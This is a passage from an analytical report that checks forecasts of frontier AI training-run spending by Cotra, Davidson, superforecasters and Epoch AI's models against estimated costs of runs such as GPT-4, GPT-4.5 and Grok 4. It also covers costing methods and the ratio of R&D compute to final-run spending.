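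Suppose the wake-up comes in 2030, when the largest run costs $4 billion and the share can still grow tenfold. At 75% a year, that takes about three years. By 2033 the largest run costs just under $80 billion, compared with $16 billion on Cotra's path. A later wake-up delays the same jump. Davidson guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, according to a 2023 Astral Codex Ten review of the model.

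Davidson's ceiling is also higher than Cotra's, which is 1% of US GDP, or about 0.25% of world output. People earn about 60% of the world's income as wages. Davidson reasoned that if AI takes over the role of human brains, the world might spend a similar share of its income on the chips that run it, and he lowered this share to allow for other costs. His report puts the lowered share at 10% of world output in one place and 30% in another. Since the largest run can use at most a tenth of all computation, it can cost at most 1% or 3% of world output, or roughly $850 billion to $2.6 trillion if world output is $85 trillion, as he assumed. In most simulations AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending gets near his limit, so the choice between 10% and 30% rarely affects the result.

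In the full model, the wake-up happens when AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson put the world's pay for human work at about $50 trillion a year, and 6% of that is around $3 trillion. This is a demanding trigger, and Davidson himself writes that the wake-up will probably come well before AI produces that much value, once people have seen impressive demonstrations. A task threshold is convenient because the model already tracks tasks, but investors can act earlier, based on what they expect AI to do.

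Astral Codex Ten argued in 2023 that 2034 already looked much too late for the wake-up. It left open whether the wake-up had already happened, since nobody was yet treating AI like a war effort, and suggested that a single date simplifies a gradual process. That seems right, and it matters for testing the model. If investors wake up a little every year, spending grows quickly for a long time with no visible break, leaving less room for a sudden jump. Davidson noted that if training runs are scaled up early, spending can't jump hugely later, when AI is close to doing everything. He didn't conclude that developers should hurry, because hurrying might also bring the wake-up forward and leave less time for safety research.

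Davidson's model uses dollars as a count of chips. It leaves out the chance that buyers bid up the price of a given chip, so in a boom actual spending could rise considerably faster than in the model without computation also rising faster. The model also leaves out profit. Davidson called this a significant weakness, since AI companies might fail to capture the value they create and be unable to raise money for runs much above, say, $5 billion, even after many important people had recognized AI's potential.

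The extra complication lets the model include a feedback loop that Cotra's path lacks. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each year's output determines how much capital and computation the world has the next year. AI that automates some work raises output, which pays for more computation, which leads to better AI. The model also runs many simulations with different inputs, so it gives a distribution of dates for the wake-up, and its forecast reflects uncertainty about spending.

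### Extending the trend

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model handles spending more simply. It uses scaling laws to estimate how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing a reader could not tell from a person's. It projects spending by starting from the cost of a recent record run and increasing it at a yearly growth rate until it reaches a maximum share of world output. Users can change the numbers, and the growth rate and ceiling are ranges, so the result reflects uncertainty about spending.

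Readers can check an extrapolation like this, but a small disagreement about the growth rate soon becomes a large disagreement about spending. Take a run that cost $50 million in 2022, about what Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. If the cost grows 3.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for 2009 to 2022, it passes $1.6 billion in 2025 and reaches about $550 billion in 2030. If it only doubles each year, the 2030 run costs $13 billion. Both rates would have looked reasonable to someone following AI in 2023, yet the 2030 costs differ by a factor of 43.

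At the faster rate, the 2030 training run takes up more than half a percent of world output, so the spending ceiling determines the path within eight years. In Cotra's forecast, the ceiling only mattered after 2040. A forecaster who extends a fast trend therefore has to justify the ceiling much more carefully, and a trend in past costs provides no evidence of the most anyone will pay or of why growth might speed up or slow down. If investors lose confidence or AI starts to earn a lot of money, the user has to notice and change the inputs.

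### Solving for the best investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates the spending path instead of assuming one. GATE is an "integrated assessment model", a term from climate economics for a model that joins a physical or technical process to the economy. Its technical half works much like Cotra's model. Investment buys chips and pays for research, effective compute grows, and AI automates more tasks. Its economic half turns the automated work into output. The model sets investment in each year from 2025 on to maximize economic value over time.

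The investment divides between computation and research, and Epoch AI gives the research part as an equation. For software it is:

g(t) = θ × S(t)^(−φ) × I(t)^λ

Here g is the rate at which software efficiency improves, S is the efficiency already reached and I is the money spent on software research that year. The constant θ sets the general pace. A positive φ means progress gets harder as software improves, and λ is how strongly progress responds to money. If λ were 0.5, quadrupling the research budget would double the rate of improvement. The model adds a term that slows progress as software nears a limit, and it treats hardware the same way. Spending therefore also makes future chips cheaper and future algorithms better, unlike in Cotra's model.

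Davidson's figures show why a calculation like this leads to very large investments. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Someone who spends on behalf of the whole economy would pay up to that much to have such AI a year sooner. When Davidson wrote, the market for AI chips was worth around $20 billion a year, about 1/500 of that. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, the sum worth paying would be 50 times the size of the market. So almost any optimising model that assumes full automation is possible and valuable produces a best investment far larger than the actual one.

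Investment in GATE stays finite mostly because the model includes adjustment costs on both computing and other capital, so the economy pays extra to build factories, power plants and data centres quickly. These costs determine how much is invested in the early years, and they are hard to measure because nobody has tried to expand chip production at anything like the speed in the model. Users can change them, along with the limits on hardware efficiency, the returns to research and the computation required for full automation. Epoch AI published an interactive version for this purpose, hoping to make the debate about AI's economic effects more transparent.

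An optimal path describes what would be worth spending if the model's assumptions held and everyone knew it. Actual spending may differ because investors don't receive the whole benefit of their investment, may doubt that automation will work, and can't borrow against income that may arrive in ten years. The path is useful evidence that there could be an economic case for a $100 billion run, but it doesn't show when the run would happen, because investors may take five years or twenty to accept that case.

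GATE is also hard to compare with the other paths, a difficulty Greenblatt raised in a review for Epoch AI. Greenblatt pointed out that the paper doesn't discuss how developers divide computation between research experiments and the training and running of models. A total for AI investment can therefore be compared with Cotra's path only after choosing a ratio between that total and the final run. Greenblatt also found it unclear how far the model lets better AI speed up research, and doubted that changing the parameters would fix this.

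### Slower growth and company revenue

The AI Futures Project's models of December 2025 and August 2026 assume that the growth of computation slows, and they link AI progress to the revenue of the companies that build it. The argument for a slowdown is stronger than the one for Cotra's choice of 2025 if the largest developers already use a substantial part of the world's AI chips, because their computation then can't grow much faster than chip production. Davidson's growth rate falls from 97% to 22% for the same reason.

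Revenue is useful here partly because of simple bookkeeping. Leaving aside money from investors, the cost of a company's largest run is:

cost of the run = revenue × share spent on computation × share of the computation used for the run

A company that earns $100 billion a year, spends half of it on computation and uses a fifth of that for one training run can pay $10 billion for the run. It can raise these two shares for a while, but even raising both to 100% would only increase spending on the run tenfold, and would leave no money for staff and no computation for customers. In the long run, a company that funds its runs from revenue can increase spending on them only as fast as its revenue grows.

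A forecaster can check assumptions about revenue because companies and journalists report it several times a year, while nobody can observe what a company would be willing to spend. Revenue is also some evidence of how useful AI has become, because customers pay for work it has done.

The link between revenue and spending has two weaknesses. AI companies raise money from investors who expect future income, so spending can run well ahead of revenue for years and then drop when the investors change their minds. And if a model uses progress to predict revenue and revenue to predict progress, an error in either prediction carries over to the other. The calculation would not cover a run that a government paid for, as in Cotra's argument for her ceiling.

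### The approaches compared

The table puts the five approaches next to each other. Dollar figures are for the largest single run.

| Forecast | Starting level | Growth and limit | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | Doubles every 8.4 years on average, to about $300 million in 2050 | Doubt about whether AI will pay | What developers would do if TAI looked close |
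| Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, 2023 | $10 million in 2022, $4 billion in 2030 | After the wake-up 97% a year, later 22%; at most 1% or 3% of world output | Investors reacting to better AI, and limits on chip production | Profits, rising chip prices, a gradual wake-up |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | Cost of a recent record run | A yearly rate from a range, up to a share of world output | Uncertainty about the growth rate | Any cause for the rate to change |
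| *GATE*, 2025 | Calculated, from 2025 on | Whatever gives the most economic value, held back by adjustment costs | What AI would be worth to the whole economy | Doubtful investors, and the cost of the final run by itself |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 and 2026 | Computation that AI companies already use | Growth slows | Whether customers pay for AI | Spending by governments |

For 2030, the superforecasters' median forecast of spending on a training run is about $100 million. The researcher who weighed them against Cotra puts it at about $2 billion, Davidson at $4 billion and Cotra at $5.7 billion. The last three figures are fairly close but not independent. The researcher started from Cotra's two estimates for 2025, and Davidson noted that his guess was in line with her projection. Davidson also thought a large company might pay only a third of the cloud rental price for its computation,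 so his $4 billion run could cost it nearer $1 billion.

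## What the largest training runs cost, against the assumed path

AI developers rarely publish what a training run cost them. Anyone who wants to check Cotra's $1 billion for 2025, or the forecasts that came after it, has to use outsiders' estimates, which multiply three quantities:

cost of the run = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI. They can be wrong by a factor of three or more, which is enough to change whether some forecasts look accurate.

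### Estimating chip-hours

The number of chips times the number of hours gives the chip-hours of a run, and some developers report this figure. If a developer reports only the FLOP, a researcher can work backwards:

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills in its database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training computation by comparing its test scores with those of models whose computation is known.

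The institute had to rely on second-hand reports about GPT-4's training hardware and the length of the run. It labels its compute figure "speculative", which means the true value could be higher or lower by a factor of about 31.

### Rental price and amortised cost

Researchers can estimate the price of a chip-hour from rental rates or from the purchase price of the hardware. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods on the same runs, with 142 prices for 24 kinds of chip.

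For the rental method, they looked up what the developer's likely cloud provider charged for the chip around the time of the run. They used the price for a three-year commitment because their own requests for quotes showed that large customers pay well below the list price. Even so, they expected this method to overstate the cost for developers that own their chips or have private deals.

The other method gives the amortised cost, which is the share of the cluster's purchase price that the run uses up, plus electricity. A cluster is still useful after a run, but it is worth less, mainly because better chips have come out. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the value falls by 0.14 OOMs a year, so that after one year a chip is worth 72% of its original price. The cost of the hardware for one run is then approximately:

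value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The calculation uses 8,760 hours per year and a yearly depreciation rate of 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10). The value of a chip includes its share of the server and the network. For a typical Nvidia chip, including the server multiplies the price by about 1.64, and including the network multiplies it by another 1.23. On average, 44% of the amortised cost went on chips, 29% on the rest of the server, 17% on the network and 9% on energy. The calculation excludes buildings.

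Google trains on its own chips, called TPUs, which it doesn't sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what one costs Google. They settled on about $5,000, which is between an estimate of the manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. They say an estimate of one run's amortised cost could be off by a factor of three or four for Nvidia chips and a factor of five for TPUs.

Rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average. The gap is probably wider for Google, because its amortised estimates are based on the low cost of its in-house chips.

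Two developers published enough cost data to check the rental and amortised methods. Meta's logbook for its language model OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a language model trained by an international group of researchers on a public grant, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million. The rental method gave $2 million and the amortised method $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The amortised estimate was too low both times, but both runs were small, and the developers' own cost figures are also rough.

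### One run costed both ways

Epoch AI used both methods to estimate the cost of training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch started from an estimate of 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100.

The rental method multiplies the GPU-hours a run used by the hourly rental price. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and at $2 the run cost $492 million.

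The hardware cost under the amortised method can be found by subtracting the electricity bill from the total. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment in the cluster and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three quarters of the result because average draw in training is below the peak. That comes to 1.28 kilowatts per chip and about 310 gigawatt-hours for the run. At 13 cents a kilowatt-hour, near the middle of Epoch AI's price range, the electricity bill is about $40 million. Epoch AI's total by this method is also $490 million, which leaves $450 million for the hardware, or $1.83 per chip-hour.

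The formula of Cottier and colleagues gives nearly the same price if the chips were a year old. An H100 cost about $33,000 in 2023, or $67,000 with its share of the server and network. A year later, that hardware is worth $48,000 and costs $1.77 per hour to use. If it had lost two years of value, the hourly cost would be $1.29 and the whole run would cost about $360 million.

The close match between the two methods gives only limited support to their results, because both start from the same 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimated that number from its knowledge of Grok 3, the previous model, and from xAI's statements about how much it had scaled up training, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

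A third calculation starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known run. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the run needs 280 million to 470 million chip-hours, which cost $560 million to $940 million at $2 each. To do the run in the estimated 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have to reach 57% of peak. So either xAI used a lower-precision format, in which the chip is faster, or one of the two estimates, FLOP or chip-hours, is off. If the FLOP estimate is too high, 246 million chip-hours at 30% to 50% utilisation give 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

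### The record since 2020

The table lists the most expensive runs with public cost estimates, in order of release date. The range for GPT-4.5 covers the middle 80% of outcomes. The ranges for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra use the general error bands from Cottier and colleagues.

| Release | Run | Final-run cost | Method | Rough range | In 2020 dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | $1.8 million | Amortised | $0.5–7 million | $1.5 million | Cottier and colleagues |
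| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | $10 million | Round figure | – | $9 million | Davidson |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $40 million | Amortised | $12–160 million | $34 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | $30 million | Amortised | $6–150 million | $25 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | $390 million | Rental | $200–750 million | $320 million | Epoch AI |
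| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | $490 million | Both | $470–540 million from the rental price alone | $390 million | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | No public estimate clearly above Grok 4 | – | – | – | – | – |

Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost of the whole GPT-3 project at $4 million, and their central estimate is that a project uses 2.2 times as much computation as its final run. Dividing the cost by 2.2 gives $1.8 million for the final run. The same method gives $41 million for GPT-4's final run, based on their $90 million for the whole project. That is close to their direct estimate of $40 million, so the method seems reliable.

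Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end, but they are unlikely to all be off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 80% range is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

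Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total. A GPT-4.5 run of $390 million would fit within that total, but one of $1 billion would not. The $500 million and $390 million estimates share many inputs, so comparing them is only a check on consistency.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 from May to September 2024 but released it in February 2025. The year of a spending record therefore depends on whether one dates it by the training run or by the model's release, which matters a lot for the tournament's forecast for the end of 2024.

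The table has no row for 2021 because Cottier and colleagues don't single out a run from that year. It also has no row for 2024, when the main released models seem to have cost about as much as GPT-4. For example, Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main new model that spring, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $16 million to $80 million at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour.

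Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month. In July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, about the level Grok 4 had already set. Some developer may well have spent more by then on a run that outsiders knew too little about to estimate.

### Runs that last longer

Developers have made training runs more expensive both by using more chips and by running them for longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. On that trend, the largest runs lasted less than a month in 2020 and between four and five months in 2025.

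Growth from longer training runs should run out. The longer a run takes, the more its developer misses out on better chips and algorithms that appear in the meantime, and a competitor who starts later can use them to overtake it. Epoch AI estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making sense, with a range of 6 to 14 months, and that the trend will reach that limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

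Longer runs help explain why the cost of runs grew faster than the cost of clusters. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, the cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and the purchase price of the cluster by a factor of 1.9. The ratio of the two, 1.3, is close to the yearly growth in training time. Once runs stop getting longer, spending on a run can grow only as fast as spending on the cluster. If the cost of a run had been growing 2.4-fold a year, its growth would then slow to about 1.7-fold, unless developers built clusters faster in response.

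### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues estimated growth in training costs from 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by computation at release. The amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and the rental cost by a factor of 2.5. The estimates changed little when they varied the depreciation rate or how long a developer had owned the chips before training. Excluding the runs on Google's TPUs, however, raised the growth rate to about 2.9.

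Epoch AI's estimates since then have been similar or higher. *Data on AI Models* (2025) still gave 2.4 in September 2025, and by November 2026 *Trends in AI* (2026) gave 3.5.

| Source | Runs | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 124 systems of all sizes, 2009–2022 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Large systems only, from September 2015 | 1.6 (1.3–2.5) |
| Cottier and colleagues, amortised | 41 frontier models, to 2023 | 2.4 (2.0–2.9) |
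| Cottier and colleagues, rental | 36 frontier models, to 2023 | 2.5 (2.1–3.1) |
| Cottier and colleagues, amortised, no TPUs | 22 frontier models, to 2023 | 2.9 (2.4–3.7) |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Frontier models | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Not specified | 3.5 |

The jump to 3.5 is consistent with two other figures on the same dashboard. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.4. Epoch AI doesn't explain on the dashboard how it arrived at 3.5, so the figure isn't clearly a correction of the 2.4. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the years before 2020 and systems other than language models.

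Comparing individual record runs gives a cruder measure. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost in constant dollars rose by a factor of nearly 12 in 28 months, or 2.9 a year. But that uses GPT-4's amortised cost, while the estimate for Grok 4 is the same whether it is amortised or based on rental prices. If GPT-4 cost about $80 million at rental prices, twice its amortised cost, the growth factor was 2.1 a year.

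Cottier and colleagues predicted a $1 billion run by the start of 2027, based on costs growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million. Their trend reaches about $310 million in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out at around $460 million in the same 2023 dollars. That put the record 50% above the trend. A year later the trend had reached $740 million and the record had hardly moved, so it was some way below the trend. Both gaps are well within the error of the estimates.

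It is unclear whether the quiet year after Grok 4 means that growth has stopped. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives some reasons why developers might hold back from larger runs. Companies were using a great deal of computation on experiments to find out which training methods work before committing to a long run. Grok 4 was also a discouraging example, because it used more pretraining data than any earlier model but reviewers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

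A one-year pause is still weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. By these estimates, GPT-4's training run remained the most expensive for nearly two years, and then GPT-4.5's cost about ten times as much. In late 2024, the record had not grown since March 2023, although OpenAI had just finished training GPT-4.5.

### No 2025 run reached $1 billion

Cotra's path is in 2020 dollars. The series from Cottier and colleagues, which Our World in Data republishes in *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), is in 2023 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 18% from 2020 to 2023 and by about 25% from 2020 to 2025, so the $490 million cost of Grok 4, the largest run of 2025, is about $390 million in 2020 dollars. That is about 40% of what Cotra assumed, compared with about half before adjusting for inflation.

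Her interim figures allow a comparison at earlier dates. All amounts in the table are in 2020 dollars.

| When the run took place | Cotra's path | Estimated record | Path ÷ record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 (GPT-4) | $130 million | $34 million amortised, about $70 million rental | 2 to 4 |
| Mid-2024 (GPT-4.5) | $500 million | $320 million | 1.6 |
| First half of 2025 (Grok 4) | $1 billion | $390 million | 2.6 |

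Actual spending was below the assumed path every time, by a similar factor in 2022 and 2025. This is a good result for a 2020 forecast covering an increase of more than a hundredfold. The assumed growth rate between 2022 and 2025 was about right, so the main error was already there in 2022. The forecast had developers scaling up sharply in 2021, but this happened later.

Her conservative estimate of $300 million for 2025 was about 25% too low, while the central figure was 2.6 times too high.

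That conclusion depends on how the run is costed, though. The midpoint between her two estimates on a logarithmic scale is about $550 million. Assuming chips that had lost two years of value, Grok 4 cost about $290 million in 2020 dollars, almost exactly her conservative figure. Costed from its FLOP at 50% utilisation, it cost $450 million, which is still closer to the conservative figure. At 30% utilisation it cost $750 million, which is closer to her central figure but still below $1 billion.

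Cotra's price of computation spreads the cost of a chip over its working life, as both costing methods do. At her 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an H100 that costs $50,000 with its server and network has to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP, which takes about 19 months at 40% utilisation, so her spending figures can't be purchase prices. Measured by purchase price, developers were close to $1 billion three years early, because the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the run.

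People inside the industry expected the $1 billion run sooner. Cottier and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. The only public estimate for a 2024 run on that scale is $390 million, for GPT-4.5. Amodei may have known of a run that outsiders have not identified, or he may have been counting more than the final run.

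### When the record overtakes the path

After 2025 Cotra's spending grows 1.41 times a year. Every growth estimate in the table above is higher, including the 1.6 for large systems from 2023. If the largest run of 2025 started at a fraction s of Cotra's $1 billion and its cost grows by a factor g each year, it catches up with her path after:

t = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ 1.41) years

With s = 0.5 and g = 2.4, that takes 1.3 years. The table shows how far the answer depends on the inputs.

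| Growth in the record per year | From $0.5 billion | From $0.39 billion (Grok 4 in 2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (2.4 without longer runs) | 3.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 2.0 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 2.4 | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 3.5 | 0.8 years | 1.0 year |

If the record cost of a training run grows from mid-2025 at its historical rate, a factor of 2.4 a year, it reaches the assumed path in autumn 2026, or in spring 2027 with the inflation correction. At a factor of 3.5 a year, it has already crossed the path. If runs had stopped getting longer in 2025 and nothing had replaced that source of growth, the record would stay below the path until about 2030.

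If the cost of the largest run had grown 2.4 times a year from $0.5 billion, a developer would have spent about $1.6 billion on a single run in the autumn of 2026. No public estimate describes a run that expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so about a sixth of that spending could have covered such a run.

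After a few years, the growth rate matters much more than the starting level. If the cost of the largest run starts at $390 million and grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches about $31 billion in 2030, more than five times Cotra's $5.7 billion. The gap would be 14-fold if Cotra had also started at $390 million and kept her growth rate, so her high starting level makes up for part of her slow growth.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that Cotra was "pretty close" on spending, but it defined willingness to spend as the money that companies put into chips and data centres for AI, which is a broader measure than the cost of a final run. Based on figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data, it also thinks both Cotra and Davidson underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute.

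### The right computation at the wrong price

The forecast depends on computation, which Cotra predicted more accurately than spending. Her spreadsheet has 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar (AlphaStar's 10¹⁷ after two doublings), so her $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 4 used an estimated 1.25 times the computation she assumed for the largest run, because two errors largely offset each other. The run cost about 40% of what she assumed, but 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $390 million is 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, about three times her figure (0.39 × 3.2 ≈ 1.25).

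If Grok 4 took only 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lowest figure that normal utilisation implies, Cotra's assumed computation for 2025 was about 50% too high. Her figure is still close to both estimates for Grok 4. The computation she assumes doubles every 13 months, so an error of this size shifts the forecast by less than a year. Replacing her $1 billion with the observed $390 million while keeping her chip price would make the model worse, because it would then assume 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, which is below even the low estimate for Grok 4.

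### Scoring the other forecasts

The tournament's superforecasters expected a largest run of $35 million by the end of 2024. This was about right for released models on amortised cost. GPT-4 cost $34 million in 2020 dollars and Gemini Ultra $25 million, although both would cost more at rental prices. But the question included unreleased models, and OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 three months before the deadline. GPT-4.5 cost about $320 million in 2020 dollars, nine times the median forecast. Even with every input to that estimate at its lowest value, it cost three times the forecast.

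The panel's forecasts for later years look worse. Training GPT-4.5 in 2024 cost more than both the panel's median forecast for 2030 ($100 million) and its 95th percentile ($250 million), and training Grok 4 probably cost more than the median for 2050 ($300 million).

The panel's estimate of the price of computation was closer than Cotra's. The comparison of the two sets of inputs took 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar from the panel's answers, and the actual figure was 1.3 × 10¹⁸. But $35 million at the panel's price buys only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of what Grok 4 used. OpenAI's 2018 trend of tenfold growth a year implies 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, 20 times more than Grok 4 used.

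The next table compares the forecasts with Grok 4's cost of $390 million in 2020 dollars and with a growth rate of 2.4. Davidson gave no figure for 2025, so the table uses one based on steady growth from his $10 million for 2022 to his $4 billion for 2030.

| Forecast | Largest run in 2025 | Error in the level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, central | $1 billion | 2.6 times too high | 1.41 |
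| Cotra, conservative | $300 million | 1.3 times too low | 1.41 |
| XPT superforecasters | $35 million | 11 times too low | 1.09 |
| Researcher who weighed both | $650 million | 1.7 times too high | 1.26 |
| Davidson | About $100 million | 4 times too low | 2.1 |

None of the forecasts in the table got both the spending level and the growth rate right. The researcher's compromise has a better level than Cotra's central figure, but its longer doubling time, meant to correct her optimism, is further from the growth rate so far. Davidson has the best growth rate, but his level is too low, partly because he started from PaLM instead of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and kept private until March 2023. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach his $4 billion around the beginning of 2028, two years ahead of his date.

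The accuracy of simply extending the trend, as Epoch AI's Direct Approach does, depends heavily on the growth rate chosen. If costs grow from a $50 million run in 2022 at Epoch AI's historical rate for systems of all sizes, the 2025 run costs about three times the estimate for Grok 4. If they double each year, it costs $400 million, within 20% of the Grok 4 estimate in nominal dollars. Both growth rates were reasonable choices in 2023, so the closer match was partly luck.

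*GATE* and the AI Futures Project's models can't be checked against the cost of individual training runs, because they use totals for the whole economy or a whole company.

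## Spending beyond the final run, and the 1% of GDP ceiling

By public estimates, the largest training runs up to 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The companies behind them were paying tens of billions a year for computation. Cotra's model connects the two kinds of spending by assuming that a project costs five times as much as its final run (she expected a ratio of 2 to 10) and by setting a ceiling on megaproject spending of 1% of GDP a year for five years.

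### Where OpenAI's computation went

Epoch AI worked out what OpenAI paid cloud companies for computation in 2024. The figures come from investor documents reported on by The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research computation, part of a larger sum it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

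It then estimated the cost of the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of the first quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. These include GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo. The window runs later than the calendar year because models usually come out some months after training. Together the final runs cost about $480 million, so OpenAI's R&D computation cost 10.4 times as much as its final runs.

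The other 90% went to small-scale trials, synthetic data (training material that a model generates), basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and the "derisking runs" that developers do to prepare for a large final run.

The ratio depends on the guess about research computation. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years instead of two, R&D came to $6 billion and the ratio is 12.5. If research computation cost only $1 billion in total, the ratio is 8.3. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of the year are projections.

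### Three companies compared

In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange and had to publish their spending. Denain and Wu took the companies' R&D compute spending from the listing documents. They estimated the FLOP used in the final training run of each released model and converted it to dollars at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computation | Share in final runs | Final runs | R&D ÷ final runs |
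|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |

MiniMax's ratio is the least certain, because a large part of its final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs take 12.2% of R&D computation and the ratio is 8.2. That overstates the ratio for the remaining models, since the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's ratio of 8.1 is probably too low, because its published figure covers fees to cloud companies but omits computers that it owns.

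Denain and Wu suggest that OpenAI's ratio might be the highest because a company at the frontier has many plausible research directions and has to pay to find out which ones work. A company further behind can read the frontier companies' papers, train on the output of their models, or learn from them that something is possible. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for use in training. Z.ai doesn't fit it well. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI also points out that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

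The explanation fits poorly with Cotra's forecast. She expected the ratio to fall as runs got bigger, but in this small sample the company with by far the biggest runs has the highest ratio. The three companies differ in many other ways, though, and figures from a single period can't show a trend. OpenAI's ratio could still have fallen a long way since 2020, when Cotra thought 10 to 100 was typical.

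### What belongs in the ratio

Denain and Wu count only spending on computation, including failed runs and abandoned models but excluding inference. Cotra's definition of all-in costs, which Rose Hadshar quotes in her comparison of Cotra's inputs with the tournament's, covers salaries, data and training environments as well as computation for experiments. The observed ratios are therefore too low to compare directly with Cotra's 2 to 10.

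Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much is missing. Epoch AI puts the company's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. According to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on computation than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Anthropic's non-compute costs were therefore below $4.9 billion, or at most 1.2 times its training costs. If OpenAI's spending was split similarly in 2024, its all-in ratio was between 10 and 23. The top of that range is surely too high, because much of the non-compute spending has nothing to do with building models.

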